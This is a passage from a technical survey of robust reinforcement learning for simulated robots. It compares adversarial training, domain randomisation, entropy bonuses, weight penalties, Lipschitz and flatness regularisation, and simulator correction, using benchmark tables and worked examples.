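Another choice is whether the parameters may change during an episode. The standard RRLS test is static, with one setting per episode. In a dynamic test, an adversary can pick a new setting at every step, which is too pessimistic for something like a torso mass. In static tests by Tanabe and colleagues on the two-parameter hopper, M3DDPG, which is designed for such changes, had a worst-case return of 258. The DDPG version of M2TD3, which assumes fixed parameters, scored 430.

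Zouitine and colleagues compared several methods, all built on TD3, on the three-parameter sets. On a scale where ordinary TD3 scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1, domain randomisation scored 0.52 in the worst case and RARL 0.33. On average return, domain randomisation scored 1.68 and RARL −0.30, so RARL did worse on average than ordinary TD3. The ranking is uncertain because M2TD3's worst-case score had a standard deviation of about 1 on this scale.

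### IWOCS: one ordinary problem at a time

Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson (2024), in *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems*, separated the search for bad parameters from the training of policies. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the formal name for a task with states, actions and rewards.) Their method, IWOCS, short for Incremental Worst-Case Search, works as follows:

1. Train a default policy with domain randomisation.
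2. Search the uncertainty set for the parameters where the current policy earns least.
3. Train a new policy at that one setting with SAC, an ordinary algorithm that also rewards some randomness in the actions. Train a network to predict the next state at that setting too.
4. Combine the policies. At each step, consider only those whose network predicted the latest state well, and use the one with the lowest predicted return. If none qualifies, use the default policy.
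5. Search again for the worst parameters. Stop if they are no longer worse than predicted, or after three or four rounds.

Each new policy trains against a fixed worst case, so the dynamics don't change during its training. The theory behind the method assumes that the worst transition can be chosen separately for every state and action. This isn't possible when the choice is among masses, because changing the torso's mass affects every state. Zouitine and colleagues note that the MuJoCo tasks break the assumption.

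Step 4 also gives IWOCS an advantage over M2TD3. Prediction errors depend on the robot's mass and friction as well as its state, so the check can help select a policy trained for similar dynamics. The combined policy therefore has a simple form of memory, which may partly explain why IWOCS had higher average returns than domain randomisation on 9 of 11 tasks.

Zouitine and colleagues report an average worst-case score of 2.04 for a variant that searches a grid of parameters and 1.88 for the standard version, which uses an evolutionary search. The scale again sets TD3 at 0 and M2TD3 at 1, so the grid variant improved on TD3 by about twice as much as M2TD3 did. Its returns were not necessarily twice as high as M2TD3's.

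The grid variant's lead comes entirely from three of the 11 tasks. It scored 6.52 and 4.94 on the two hopper tasks and 2.82 on the pendulum, but averaged 1.02 on the other eight, about the same as M2TD3.

The intermediate results also show how much of the gain came from searching for worst cases. The table gives worst-case returns on four of the two-parameter tasks.

| Task | Default policy, before the search | IWOCS, grid variant | M2TD3 |
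| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ant | 500 | 2,270 | 4,130 |
| Half-cheetah | 1,570 | 3,020 | 2,610 |
| Hopper | 3,350 | 3,358 | 533 |
| Walker | 3,770 | 4,100 | 3,140 |

On the hopper, the search added nothing. The default policy, trained with domain randomisation, already had six times M2TD3's worst-case return. The base algorithm probably explains much of this, because plain SAC trained only at the nominal setting scored 1,400, also well above M2TD3. The search made a large difference on the half-cheetah and the ant, although IWOCS still scored far below M2TD3 on the ant.

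IWOCS used the same number of simulated steps as M2TD3, but it took about twice as long to run as plain SAC, for example 38 hours instead of 20 on the two-parameter hopper.

### Rankings since 2025

*Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports higher returns than both M2TD3 and domain randomisation when the physics changes at test time. Its method trains in a single fixed environment, so it doesn't need a simulator with adjustable parameters. The domain randomisation baseline used PPO, so it is unclear how the method compares with the strong SAC policies in the IWOCS experiments.

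The broadest recent comparison is *RobustRLlib*, by Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that proved the bounds on randomisation. It tests 14 robust methods and 6 standard ones, including RARL and domain randomisation but not M2TD3 or IWOCS. Scores are scaled so that 0 and 100 are fixed reference returns for each task. The robust methods led by 10.3 points under the mildest changes, but their lead was smallest, at 5.1 points, under the most severe changes, where policies lost the most return.

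Domain randomisation with SAC did best under changed dynamics, even though it varied the simulator's parameters by only 10 per cent either way on the walking and hopping tasks. RARL used PPO or TRPO, and SAC-type algorithms generally scored higher on these tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the adversary.

A wider set can also make randomised training less effective. In *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026), narrow randomisation often improved transfer over nominal training, but widening the ranges could reduce the gain.

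### Robustness to a different disturbance

RARL's original tests are the best evidence that robustness to one kind of disturbance can carry over to another. Policies trained against adversarial forces coped better with new masses and friction. NR-MDP, another method in the RRLS comparison, had the opposite result. It trains policies against an adversary that interferes with the robot's actions, and its hopper policies still scored 3,140 against that adversary. But when masses and friction changed, NR-MDP's worst-case scores were below those of ordinary TD3 on all five tasks.

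In *RobustRLlib*, randomised SAC policies coped best with delayed actions, although their training had varied only physical parameters such as gravity and body shape. The disturbance a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it did best. Chen and colleagues also combined several disturbances on the hopper and on a pushing task. The strongest robust policies fell below half of their undisturbed scores, and on the hopper, delay alone cut scores by about two thirds.

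These benchmarks train and test policies in the same physics engine, so they don't test whether policies can handle errors in the engine itself. Varying the masses and friction cannot reproduce the effects of a faulty contact model, but an adversary pushing on the foot might. Training RARL policies and policies with random masses in one engine, then running both in another, would test whether adversarial forces have this advantage.

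## Smaller networks and regularisation

Domain randomisation and adversaries change the dynamics that a policy trains on. An engineer can instead keep the nominal simulator and restrict the policy, either with a smaller network or with regularisation, meaning a penalty, noise or a constraint that discourages finely tuned policies. If deep networks are brittle because they have enough capacity to memorise a simulator, as Rajeswaran and colleagues suggested in 2016, a much smaller policy should be less brittle.

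### Policies with few adjustable numbers

A year after that claim, Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, tested whether the standard tasks need deep networks at all. Their simplest policy is linear:

a = Ws + b + noise

For the hopper, W and b contain 36 numbers. A network with two hidden layers of 64 units, like the one in the 2016 hopper experiments, has about 5,100 parameters. The second policy, called RBF after the radial basis functions it approximates, passes the state through several hundred sine waves with fixed random frequencies, then applies a linear rule to the results. Training adjusts only the linear rule and the amount of noise.

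The table gives the final returns of the simple policies with the noise switched off, next to published results for networks trained with TRPO.

| Task | Linear | RBF | Neural network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swimmer | 366 | 365 | 131 |
| Hopper | 3,651 | 3,810 | 3,668 |
| Half-cheetah | 4,149 | 6,620 | 4,800 |
| Walker | 5,234 | 5,867 | 5,594 |
| Ant | 4,607 | 4,816 | 5,007 |
| Humanoid | 6,440 | 6,849 | 6,482 |

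The RBF policy beat the network on five of six tasks, or three of six with the noise left on. The table shows that a high return on these tasks doesn't require a deep network. But the comparison doesn't establish which kind of policy is better, because the simple policies used a different training algorithm from the networks.

However, the simple policies were not robust when trained in the usual way. A walker that started upright and close to its normal gait walked well, but a small push made it fall. A swimmer could not turn back after the experimenters changed its heading. Rajeswaran and colleagues attribute this to the training conditions. Every episode started from nearly the same state and ended soon after a mistake, so the policies learned what to do only along one path.

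They then changed the tasks so that some episodes began with the robot lying on the ground or facing the wrong way, and a fall no longer ended the episode. They also adjusted the rewards and made some robots heavier or weaker. To separate the effects, they compared policies trained with episodes that ended at a fall, policies trained without that rule, and policies trained without it but from varied starting states. They pushed each hopper and walker for half a second and measured how far it travelled. Varied starts were important for the best results, even though none of the policies had been pushed in training.

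The 2017 paper also describes the RBF policy as more robust, so the type of policy may have had some effect. But small policies were brittle when trained from a narrow range of starting states, and varying the starts alone made them robust, so high capacity did not cause this brittleness. On the modified walker task, an RBF policy with 500 sine waves scored highest and a neural network came second. The linear policy learned to get up and walk, but less efficiently.

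These tests used pushes and turns, but the original claim was about changes in the simulator's parameters. A parameter change such as a heavier torso affects every step, not just the half second that a push lasts. The 2017 experiments did not compare simple and deep policies under changed masses or frictions, so they don't test that claim directly.

Other results suggest that brittleness and exploitation do not require a large network. The controller that exploited the learned Doom simulator was a single linear layer, and a policy with one adjustable number became unstable when its corrections arrived a step late. A larger network could still make the problem worse, because searching over more policies tends to find larger favourable errors. But a network that is too small may lack abilities that robustness requires, such as remembering how a puck slid a moment ago.

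### Noise on actions and observations

A simple form of regularisation adds random noise during training. The policy receives the observation s + η instead of the state s, or the simulator carries out a + ε instead of the action a. Training then maximises the average return over these disturbances.

Suppose one gait earns 100 − 50ε² when its actions are off by ε, and another earns 95 − 5ε². Without noise, training prefers the first gait. With noise of standard deviation σ, the averages are 100 − 50σ² and 95 − 5σ², so the second gait wins once σ exceeds 1/3. In general, for small noise, the average return is approximately

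J(a) + ½σ² J″(a)

where J″ is the curvature of the return as the action changes. At a peak the curvature is negative, and the sharper the peak, the more the noise costs.

Most policy-gradient methods already add noise to the actions so that the policy tries new things. In many implementations, however, training also adjusts the amount of noise. Training can reduce the noise as the policy improves, which weakens the pressure towards flatter peaks.

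The evidence on whether noise helps is mixed. Peng and colleagues' robot arm did much worse when trained without sensor noise, but Muratore and colleagues trained their nominal PPO policies with sensor noise, and those policies still failed on the ball-balancer. NR-MDP, which trains against interference with the robot's actions, did worse than ordinary TD3 when masses and friction changed.

One reason for these mixed results is that independent noise partly cancels out over time, while an error in a parameter does not. Over 100 steps, independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1 typically add up to about 10, while errors of 1 in the same direction add up to 100. Action noise also acts only through the hopper's three joint torques, which may not be able to reproduce all the directions in which a heavier torso pulls on the body.

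### Entropy bonuses

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning rewards a policy for choosing its actions at random. It maximises

E[Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) + α H(π(· | sₜ))]

where H is the entropy of the action probabilities, which is higher when they are more spread out, and α sets the size of the bonus. SAC is the best-known algorithm of this type. Unlike a fixed amount of noise, the bonus lets a policy be precise where precision matters and random elsewhere.

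*Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) compares a maximum-entropy policy with a standard one on a navigation task that has costly areas to avoid. The maximum-entropy policy moved precisely past those areas and more randomly afterwards. When a new obstacle appeared, the maximum-entropy policy often found a way round it, while the standard policy always hit it. Adding noise to the standard policy's actions also got that policy round the obstacle, but sent it into the costly areas.

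They also proved a guarantee for changed dynamics. Let p be the training dynamics and p̃ the changed dynamics. The guarantee covers every p̃ that satisfies

E[Σ log ∬ p(s′ | sₜ, a) / p̃(s′ | sₜ, a) da ds′] ≤ ε

The ratio is large when a transition that was common in training becomes rare. ε limits the total change over the whole episode, so an adversary can make large changes in a few states or small changes in many. When the entropies involved are not negative, ε is at least the policy's total entropy over the episode, so a more random policy has a larger ε.

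For any dynamics in this set, the policy's return plus entropy bonus has a guaranteed minimum. But to maximise that minimum for a reward r, the policy has to train on a different reward:

r̄ = (1/T) log r + H(s′ | s, a)

where T is the episode length and the second term is the entropy of the next state. The logarithm makes very low rewards costly, so the policy becomes more cautious. Someone who runs SAC on the original reward gets a guarantee for some other reward. The second term also requires knowledge of the dynamics, unless they are equally random everywhere.

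A worked example in the paper shows how narrow the set can be. Actions range from −10 to 10, and the next state is normally distributed with standard deviation 1. The changed dynamics shift the next state by β and raise the standard deviation to √2. By Eysenbach and Levine's calculation, the guarantee covers this change if

½β² + 5.6 ≤ ε/T

Even a shift of zero therefore needs a budget of 5.6 per step. (Redoing the integral gives 4.6.) A policy's entropy on this range of actions is at most log 20, or about 3.0, so its randomness alone does not guarantee that the budget covers the change.

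Eysenbach and Levine also point out that the changed dynamics in this example must be noisier than the original, because otherwise the left-hand side becomes infinite. A heavier torso shifts the next state without making it more random. The theorem also assumes that the dynamics have finite entropy, but in a deterministic simulator with continuous states, such as the one used for the standard hopper task, the entropy is minus infinity. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why SAC policies might tolerate a change in the hopper's mass, and the evidence for entropy bonuses there comes from experiments.

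Several of those experiments are encouraging. When masses were changed, maximum-entropy policies with a large bonus did at least about as well as NR-MDP and a related robust method, averaged over five training runs. In another test, the experimenters moved a puck 20 steps into an episode. Policies trained with bonuses of different sizes all did well without this disturbance, but only those with the largest bonus coped when the puck was moved a long way. This test is better evidence of the bonus's effect than a comparison between SAC and TD3, because only the bonus varied.

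In a third test, a robot had to insert a peg into a hole, and a program searched for the worst position for the hole. When the program could move the hole by 1.5 or 2 centimetres, only the maximum-entropy policy still succeeded. Neither policy could handle larger shifts. The maximum-entropy policy used many routes to the hole, whereas the standard one always took the same route. Some of this benefit may depend on the policy still choosing its actions at random when it runs on the robot, so an engineer who switches off the randomness to get smoother motion might lose that part of the benefit.

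In tests by Zouitine and colleagues, plain SAC, trained only at the nominal setting, also had a higher worst-case return than M2TD3 on the hopper. This fits the theory that entropy bonuses help, but SAC differs from M2TD3 in other ways.

Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025), in *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the mechanism. They trained PPO to control two chaotic systems, in which small differences grow quickly. For each system, they trained ten policies at each of five entropy bonus sizes, including zero. They then added noise to the observations and measured how much the cost rose, as a fraction of the noiseless cost.

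In the Lorenz system, a well-known three-variable model, larger bonuses made the policies more robust throughout the range. In the other system, the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, robustness improved up to an intermediate bonus and then got worse. Every test used the same physics, so these results concern faulty sensors and don't show whether the policies would tolerate a change in dynamics.

The entropy bonus shrank to zero over the first quarter of training, so all the policies spent the remaining three quarters maximising the same objective. The lasting difference in robustness must therefore come from the bonus's early effect on the weights. The more robust policies tended to have smaller weights, and their action probabilities were less sensitive to changes in those weights. This suggests that an entropy bonus may work partly by producing smoother policies, which other regularisers are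 designed to do directly.

### Errors in the reward and errors in the dynamics

For errors in the reward, the link between regularisation and robustness is exact. Take a single decision between two actions with rewards of 2 and 1. With an entropy bonus of weight 1, the best policy chooses the first action 73 per cent of the time, and its average reward plus bonus is 2.31. Now drop the bonus and let an adversary replace the rewards r with any r̃ that satisfies

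exp(r₁ − r̃₁) + exp(r₂ − r̃₂) ≤ 1

Against the worst such rewards, the same mixed policy earns exactly 2.31. A policy that always chooses the first action earns only 2.00, because the adversary can keep that action's reward at 2 and put all the increase on the action the policy never takes.

Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021) proved in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* that, for a wide class of penalties, the policy that is best under the penalised objective is also optimal for a worst-case reward. The penalty determines how far that reward can depart from the original. The result assumes that the dynamics stay fixed.

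*If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves that for any collection of reward functions, there is a single reward for which maximum-entropy training produces the most robust policy. However, the proof sets that reward to log π\*, where π\* is the robust policy itself, so one has to find the policy before one can write down the reward.

Increasing the weight α on the entropy bonus can have opposite effects on robustness to rewards and robustness to dynamics. Eysenbach and Levine show that a larger α shrinks the set of alternative rewards, around a given reward, to which the policy is robust. They recommend a larger α for robustness to dynamics, because a more random policy has a larger budget for changes in the dynamics.

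Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, worked out what a penalty needs in order to cover dynamics. Let v(s) be the return that a policy can expect from state s onwards. If the reward and the transition probabilities P may lie anywhere in an uncertainty set U, the policy's worst-case values are the largest v that satisfies, in every state,

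v(s) ≤ min over (P, r) in U of [r(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s) v(s′)]

where r(s) and P(s′ | s) are averages over the policy's actions. They replaced the minimum with a penalty Ω on the nominal model, marked with a subscript 0:

v(s) ≤ r₀(s) + γ Σ P₀(s′ | s) v(s′) − Ω(π, v)

With the right Ω, both problems have the same solution. If only the reward is uncertain, Ω depends only on the policy, as an entropy bonus does. If the transitions are uncertain, Ω must also depend on v. The method is called "twice regularised" because it penalises both the policy and the values.

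An example shows why the values matter. Suppose an error in the dynamics can move 1 per cent of the probability from the best possible next state to the worst. With γ = 0.99, the loss is

0.99 × 0.01 × (best v − worst v)

The loss is 0.99 for a robot close to falling, whose possible next states are worth 100 and 0, but about 0.01 for a robot whose next states are worth 91 and 90. An entropy bonus is the same in both states if the policy is equally random in them, so it does not reflect how dangerous each state is.

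The main advantage of the equivalence is speed, because a regularised method only evaluates a formula at each update, while a robust method normally has to search for the worst dynamics. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Derman, Men and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach to learning without a known model, including a version for deep networks.

The equivalence requires a rectangular uncertainty set, in which the dynamics in each state can be wrong independently of every other state. IWOCS relies on a similar assumption. An uncertain torso mass violates both assumptions because the mass is the same in every state. The smallest rectangular set that contains every torso mass from 5 to 7 also contains a robot whose torso is heavy in mid-air and light on landing. A policy that is robust over this set has a valid guarantee for the real masses, but may be far more cautious than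 necessary. Without rectangularity, finding the robust policy can be computationally intractable.

### Weight penalties and dropout

Weight penalties are standard in other kinds of deep learning. L2 regularisation adds λ Σ θᵢ² to the training loss, where θᵢ are the network's weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. L1 regularisation uses λ Σ |θᵢ| instead. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training, so the network can't depend too heavily on any one unit.

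Small weights limit how sharply a network's output can change with its input. With common activation functions such as tanh, the change in output per unit change in input is at most the product of the layers' norms, where a layer's norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch any input. Shrinking all the weights in a three-layer network by 10 per cent lowers this limit by 27 per cent.

*Regularization Matters in Policy Optimization* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2019) compared six regularisers on nine control tasks with four algorithms (A2C, TRPO, PPO and SAC). It counted an improvement if the average return over five training runs, minus one standard deviation, was above both the unregularised average and a minimum score. It counted harm if the average plus one standard deviation was below the unregularised average.

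| Regulariser | Improved the return | Harmed the return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L2 penalty | 53% | 0% |
| L1 penalty | 44% | 3% |
| Entropy bonus | 44% | 0% |
| Dropout | 33% | 44% |
| Limit on the size of each weight | 31% | 6% |
| Batch normalisation | 14% | 67% |

Batch normalisation rescales the signals inside the network using averages over a batch of data. Almost all the harm from batch normalisation and dropout occurred with A2C, TRPO and PPO, which learn only from fresh episodes. Both often helped with SAC, which reuses old data. The L2 penalty improved results in 67 per cent of cases on the six harder tasks, but in only 25 per cent on the hopper, walker and half-cheetah tasks, where most of the evidence on brittleness comes from.

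All these policies were tested in the environment they trained in, so the table shows that regularisation can help a policy learn, but not whether it makes the policy less brittle. A regulariser could raise the return in that environment, and the return could still fall sharply as the dynamics move away from their training values in either direction.

Liu and colleagues cite two studies that did change the environment. Farebrother and colleagues found that L2 penalties and dropout sometimes helped DQN in new modes of the same Atari game. Cobbe and colleagues found that both techniques improved generalisation to new levels, but by less than entropy bonuses or occasional random actions did. New game modes and levels differ from changes in mass or friction, so these results are only indirect evidence about changes in physics.

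### Smooth policies

Limiting the weights controls a policy's sensitivity only loosely, and some researchers limit it directly. A policy is Lipschitz continuous with constant K if

‖π(s₁) − π(s₂)‖ ≤ K ‖s₁ − s₂‖

for every pair of states. A small K means that similar states always lead to similar actions. Real motors can't follow rapid, jerky commands, so a smoother policy has less opportunity to exploit idealised ones.

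One method adds a gradient penalty to the training objective. *DAMP* (2026), which trains a humanoid robot to walk, uses

E[‖∇ₛ log π(a | s)‖²]

averaged over the states and actions from recent episodes. If the policy adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to a mean action μ(s), this works out as

(squared sensitivity of μ to s) / σ²

Doubling the sensitivity quadruples the penalty, as intended, but doubling the noise cuts it to a quarter. Training can therefore also reduce the penalty by making the actions more random, without making the mean action smoother. This matters if the robot will use only the mean action.

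*Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2025) uses spectral normalisation, which divides each layer's weights by the layer's norm. This fixes the product of the norms and so limits the policy's Lipschitz constant, K. The limit holds for all states, while the gradient penalty acts only on states that the policy visited in training. A change in dynamics can push a robot into states it rarely visited, so the limit might be more useful there.

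A smoother policy can be more robust to one error and less robust to another. A robot that tips over by itself needs a policy that reacts strongly enough to keep it upright, and smoothing can weaken that reaction. In the one-number example, a lower k made the system stable under a delay but less tolerant of a higher growth factor.

The right amount of smoothness may also differ between inputs. A humanoid may need to react strongly to a tilt of its torso but only gently to a small change in the position of its arm. According to *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026), earlier humanoid studies typically used one smoothness limit for all directions, mainly to stop the robot from shaking.

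Less shaking on a physical robot is an improvement in transfer, because the cart-pole policy that Xu and Tran trained on a simplified model shook constantly in its better runs. But it doesn't show that a policy keeps a high return when the mass or friction changes. To measure that, one could train policies with several penalty strengths, freeze them, and test each over the same range of masses, frictions and delays. The delay tests would be especially useful, since the reason to expect smoothness to help is clearest there.

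### Flat optima

Flatness-seeking methods look for weights where the return stays high even if the weights change slightly. Lee and Yoon, whose simulations linked flat returns to robustness, used sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). Applied to PPO, it aims to solve

max over θ of [ min over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of J(θ + ε) ]

where θ is the list of weights and ρ is the size of the change that the policy should tolerate. This resembles training against worst-case dynamics, but the adversary alters the policy's weights and the simulator stays the same. Each update has four steps:

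1. Find the direction in which a small change in the weights lowers the estimated return fastest.
2. Move the weights a distance ρ in that direction.
3. Calculate the gradient of the return at this worse point.
4. Go back to the original weights and update them with that gradient.

The method needs about twice as many gradient calculations as ordinary PPO, but no extra episodes and no adjustable simulator parameters.

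Lee and Yoon's theoretical result concerns disturbed actions. A small change ε in the weights shifts the policy's mean action by about Mε, where the matrix M contains the action's sensitivity to each weight. If no weight change up to size E affects the return, action shifts of up to roughly ‖M‖E should not affect it either. One gap is that a disturbance can vary freely from step to step, and a single weight change may not reproduce it. Lee and Yoon call the further link to changed dynamics informal.

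Their experiments tested policies directly under changed dynamics. They trained PPO with and without SAM at the nominal setting, five times each, and ran 100 test episodes per policy. They also compared against RARL, the method with an adversary that applies forces. The table shows the average return before and after each change in dynamics.

| Change | Task | PPO | RARL | PPO with SAM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
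| Torso 20% heavier | Half-cheetah | 4,837 → 3,865 | 6,561 → 6,016 | 6,562 → 6,210 |
| | Hopper | 3,215 → 1,556 | 3,136 → 3,078 | 3,499 → 3,508 |
| | Walker | 4,957 → 782 | 4,393 → 4,343 | 5,205 → 5,284 |
| Friction 12% lower | Half-cheetah | 4,723 → 4,774 | 6,560 → 6,516 | 6,562 → 6,539 |
| | Hopper | 3,075 → 1,580 | 3,136 → 2,161 | 3,500 → 2,728 |
| | Walker | 4,996 → 4,756 | 4,426 → 2,828 | 5,073 → 5,134 |

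With a torso 20 per cent heavier, the ordinary PPO walker lost 84 per cent of its return and the SAM walker lost nothing. On the hopper, SAM eliminated the loss caused by the heavier torso and cut the loss caused by lower friction from 49 to 22 per cent. This is the strongest evidence that regularisation alone can make policies less brittle when the physics changes, because the SAM policies trained only with the original mass and friction.

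Lee and Yoon also varied mass and friction together, and SAM did slightly worse than other methods at extremely high friction. Under action noise, the disturbance their theory covers best, SAM policies still lost between 24 and 60 per cent of their return, compared with between 54 and 88 per cent for ordinary PPO.

The comparison with RARL is less certain. RARL's nominal return on the half-cheetah was 4,996 in the action-noise test and 6,561 in the mass test, although both were measured in the unchanged environment. Ordinary PPO's nominal returns were similar in the two tests. The experiments also left out domain randomisation. Comparing SAM with a policy trained on masses within 20 per cent of nominal would show whether SAM can replace varied simulators or only add to them.

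In a separate test, Lee and Yoon added noise to the reward during training. The half-cheetah's return fell by 23 per cent with ordinary PPO and by 8 per cent with SAM. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) seeks flat optima in language-model training to discourage models from exploiting faulty rewards. *Flat-RLVR* (Kim, Lee and Yoon, 2026) also trains language models, using SAM to keep a model's correct answers varied.

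It is less clear that flatness itself explains the improvement under changed physics. Lee and Yoon measured sharpness by the largest curvature of the objective around the trained weights, where a lower number means a flatter optimum:

| Task | Sharpness, PPO | Sharpness, PPO with SAM | Loss with heavier torso, PPO | Loss with heavier torso, PPO with SAM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half-cheetah | 15,193 | 276 | 20% | 5% |
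| Hopper | 131 | 81 | 52% | none |
| Walker | 7,240 | 272 | 84% | none |

SAM made the half-cheetah's optimum 55 times flatter and the hopper's only 1.6 times flatter, yet the hopper gained more robustness. The ordinary hopper policy was also less sharp than either the half-cheetah or the walker trained with SAM, and still lost half its return. Sharpness depends on the scale of the returns and on how the network uses its weights, so the numbers may not be comparable between tasks. Within each task, the flatter policy was more robust, but SAM may also have changed the gait in other ways. Training many policies on a single task with different values of ρ could test whether, among policies with the same nominal return, sharpness predicts how much return a policy loses when the dynamics change.

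## Correcting the simulator

Training with varied simulators, adversaries or regularisation changes the policy but leaves the simulator's errors in place. An engineer can also correct the simulator using measurements from the target system. A policy finely tuned to the corrected simulator is then at least tuned to the target system.

### Fitting parameters to measurements

System identification is the search for simulator parameters that reproduce recorded behaviour. An engineer moves the robot and records the commands and sensor readings. A program then searches for the masses, friction coefficients and damping values that make the simulator's output match the recording most closely.

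In 2018, Lowrey, Kolev and colleagues, in *Reinforcement learning for non-prehensile manipulation*, used an identified simulator to train policies for three Phantom robots, small motorised arms that act as fingers. The task was to push a cylinder after a moving target. The recordings covered free movement, which depends on the arms alone, and touching, pushing and sliding, which also depend on friction and the softness of the contacts. Sensors have small errors of their own, so the program estimated the true sequence of states along with the parameters. It minimised

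Σ ‖predicted torque − applied torque‖ + Σ ‖predicted reading − actual reading‖

where the simulator calculates both predictions from the estimated states and parameters.

The policy was a linear rule with 333 coefficients that turned 36 measurements into nine motor torques. It worked on the robots without further training. To see how much a simulator error would matter, Lowrey and colleagues trained two more policies with the cylinder's mass set too high, at 0.40 kg instead of 0.34 kg. One policy trained only at 0.40 kg, and the other trained on masses drawn around 0.40 kg with a standard deviation of 0.03 kg. In the test, the target moved outwards in a spiral and then once around a circle with a radius of 4 cm. The table gives the average distance between cylinder and target over ten runs.

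| Training mass | Simulator with correct mass | Robots |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.34 kg (correct) | 2.10 cm | 2.33 cm |
| 0.40 kg | 2.65 cm | 3.40 cm |
| Ensemble around 0.40 kg | 2.15 cm | 2.52 cm |

On the robots, the wrong mass in the simulator increased the tracking error by 1.07 cm. A small ensemble removed about four fifths of that increase, even though its average mass was still wrong. The correct simulator still gave the best policy.

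The policy trained at the correct mass lost only 0.23 cm between the simulator and the robots, while the one trained at the wrong mass lost another 0.75 cm. So the remaining modelling errors harmed the policy trained at the wrong mass more. Lowrey and colleagues presume that this policy had "over-fit to the incorrect model", which would be another case of overfitting without a deep network.

All these distances are large compared with a 4 cm circle. If the spiral widened steadily and took up half the run, a cylinder that never moved would have averaged 3 cm from the target, closer than the cylinder under the wrong-mass policy. The experiment also seems to have used one policy per condition.

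System identification can only choose among the settings that a simulator offers. In Rizvi and Tomar's pendulum experiment, using estimated parameters more than halved the shortfall in return, but the target differed from the simulator only in mass and length, so some setting of the simulator matched it exactly. If the contact model is wrong, the best-fitting friction coefficient may compensate for the model's error when simulating the recorded motions but make simulations of other motions less accurate.

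### Narrowing a distribution of simulators

System identification usually produces one best value for each parameter. Rajeswaran and colleagues instead kept a whole distribution of parameters and narrowed it with data from the target. Each round has three steps:

1. Train a policy with EPOpt on simulators drawn from the current distribution.
2. Run this policy for one episode on the target.
3. Draw many parameter settings, weight each by how well it explains the episode, and fit a new distribution to the weighted settings.

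The weights follow Bayes' rule:

P(p | episode) ∝ P(p) · Π Tₚ(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

Here P(p) is the probability of the setting before the episode, and the product runs over all the steps. Because the evidence multiplies, one long episode can tell us a lot about the setting. Suppose one setting predicts the average next state exactly and another is always off by a tenth of the noise's standard deviation. A single step hardly distinguishes them, but over 1,000 steps the ratio of the better setting's probability to the other's typically grows by a factor of about 150.

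Rajeswaran and colleagues tested this on a hopper whose torso mass and friction were far from the values the initial distribution favoured. After five episodes on the target, the return exceeded 2,500, roughly what the hopper earns in a full episode without falling. After 11 episodes, the policy was good and the distribution had moved close to the true parameters. TRPO, starting from random weights and training only on the target, would have needed more than 20,000 episodes to do as well.

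This comparison counts only episodes on the target, but EPOpt also ran 240 simulated episodes for every policy update. A closer baseline would have been a policy trained in the simulator and then fine-tuned on the target, since it too could already make the hopper hop when training on the target began.

The target was another MuJoCo hopper, so one setting of the simulator matched it exactly. With a physical robot there may be no such setting, and Bayes' rule would still concentrate probability on whichever settings fit best. The ensemble could then narrow around a wrong simulator and lose the robustness that its width provided. Rajeswaran and colleagues add that sampling takes a lot of computation when there are many parameters, and works poorly when the true values were very improbable under the initial distribution.

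### Why average accuracy is the wrong aim

Developers usually fit a learned simulator by minimising its average prediction error on recorded data. But the states that matter are the ones the policy visits, and these change during training. Suppose a simulator is perfect except in one region, where its predictions are off by one unit, and 1 per cent of the data come from this region. The average error is 0.01. If the faulty region yields high reward and the policy learns to spend half its time there, the average error along the policy's path is 0.5, fifty times as high.

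Holding back some data to check the simulator doesn't solve this problem, because the held-back data come from the same states as the rest. *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* (Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues, 2018) makes the more general point that supervised learning's usual safeguards against overfitting protect predictions on familiar kinds of data, while policy optimisation steers towards states where data are scarce.

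A low average error can also reflect accuracy about things that don't matter. Dann and colleagues give the example of a room with a television showing static. A simulator that ignores the static predicts the scene badly but can give the right return for every policy. A simulator with limited capacity that tries to fit the static may get the relevant dynamics wrong.

They also argue against the opposite extreme, a simulator that only has to predict the best attainable return correctly. Two systems can have the same best return but need completely different policies to reach it.

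### A game between simulator and policy

Dann and colleagues therefore propose to fit the simulator against its most misleading policy. With T for the true dynamics and T̂ for the simulator's, the aim is

min over T̂ of [ max over π of |J(π, T) − J(π, T̂)| ]

Correcting the simulator can be treated as a game in which one player looks for the policy whose simulated return differs most from its real return, and the other adjusts the simulator to reduce that error. This reverses the usual form of robust training, where an adversary changes the dynamics and the policy is trained to perform well despite the changes.

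Searching all policies for the largest error is too expensive, so the method works with errors in single steps. Let W(s, a) be the Wasserstein distance between the true and simulated next states, which is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If a policy's expected future return changes by at most L per unit of distance between states, an error of W in the next state changes the return by at most γLW. Adding this up along the policy's path on the target gives

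|J(π, T) − J(π, T̂)| ≤ γL · E[W(s₀, a₀) + γW(s₁, a₁) + γ²W(s₂, a₂) + …]

The expectation on the right has the form of a return, with the simulator's error in place of the reward. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can therefore look for the policy that collects the most error, and the data from that policy show where the simulator needs correcting.

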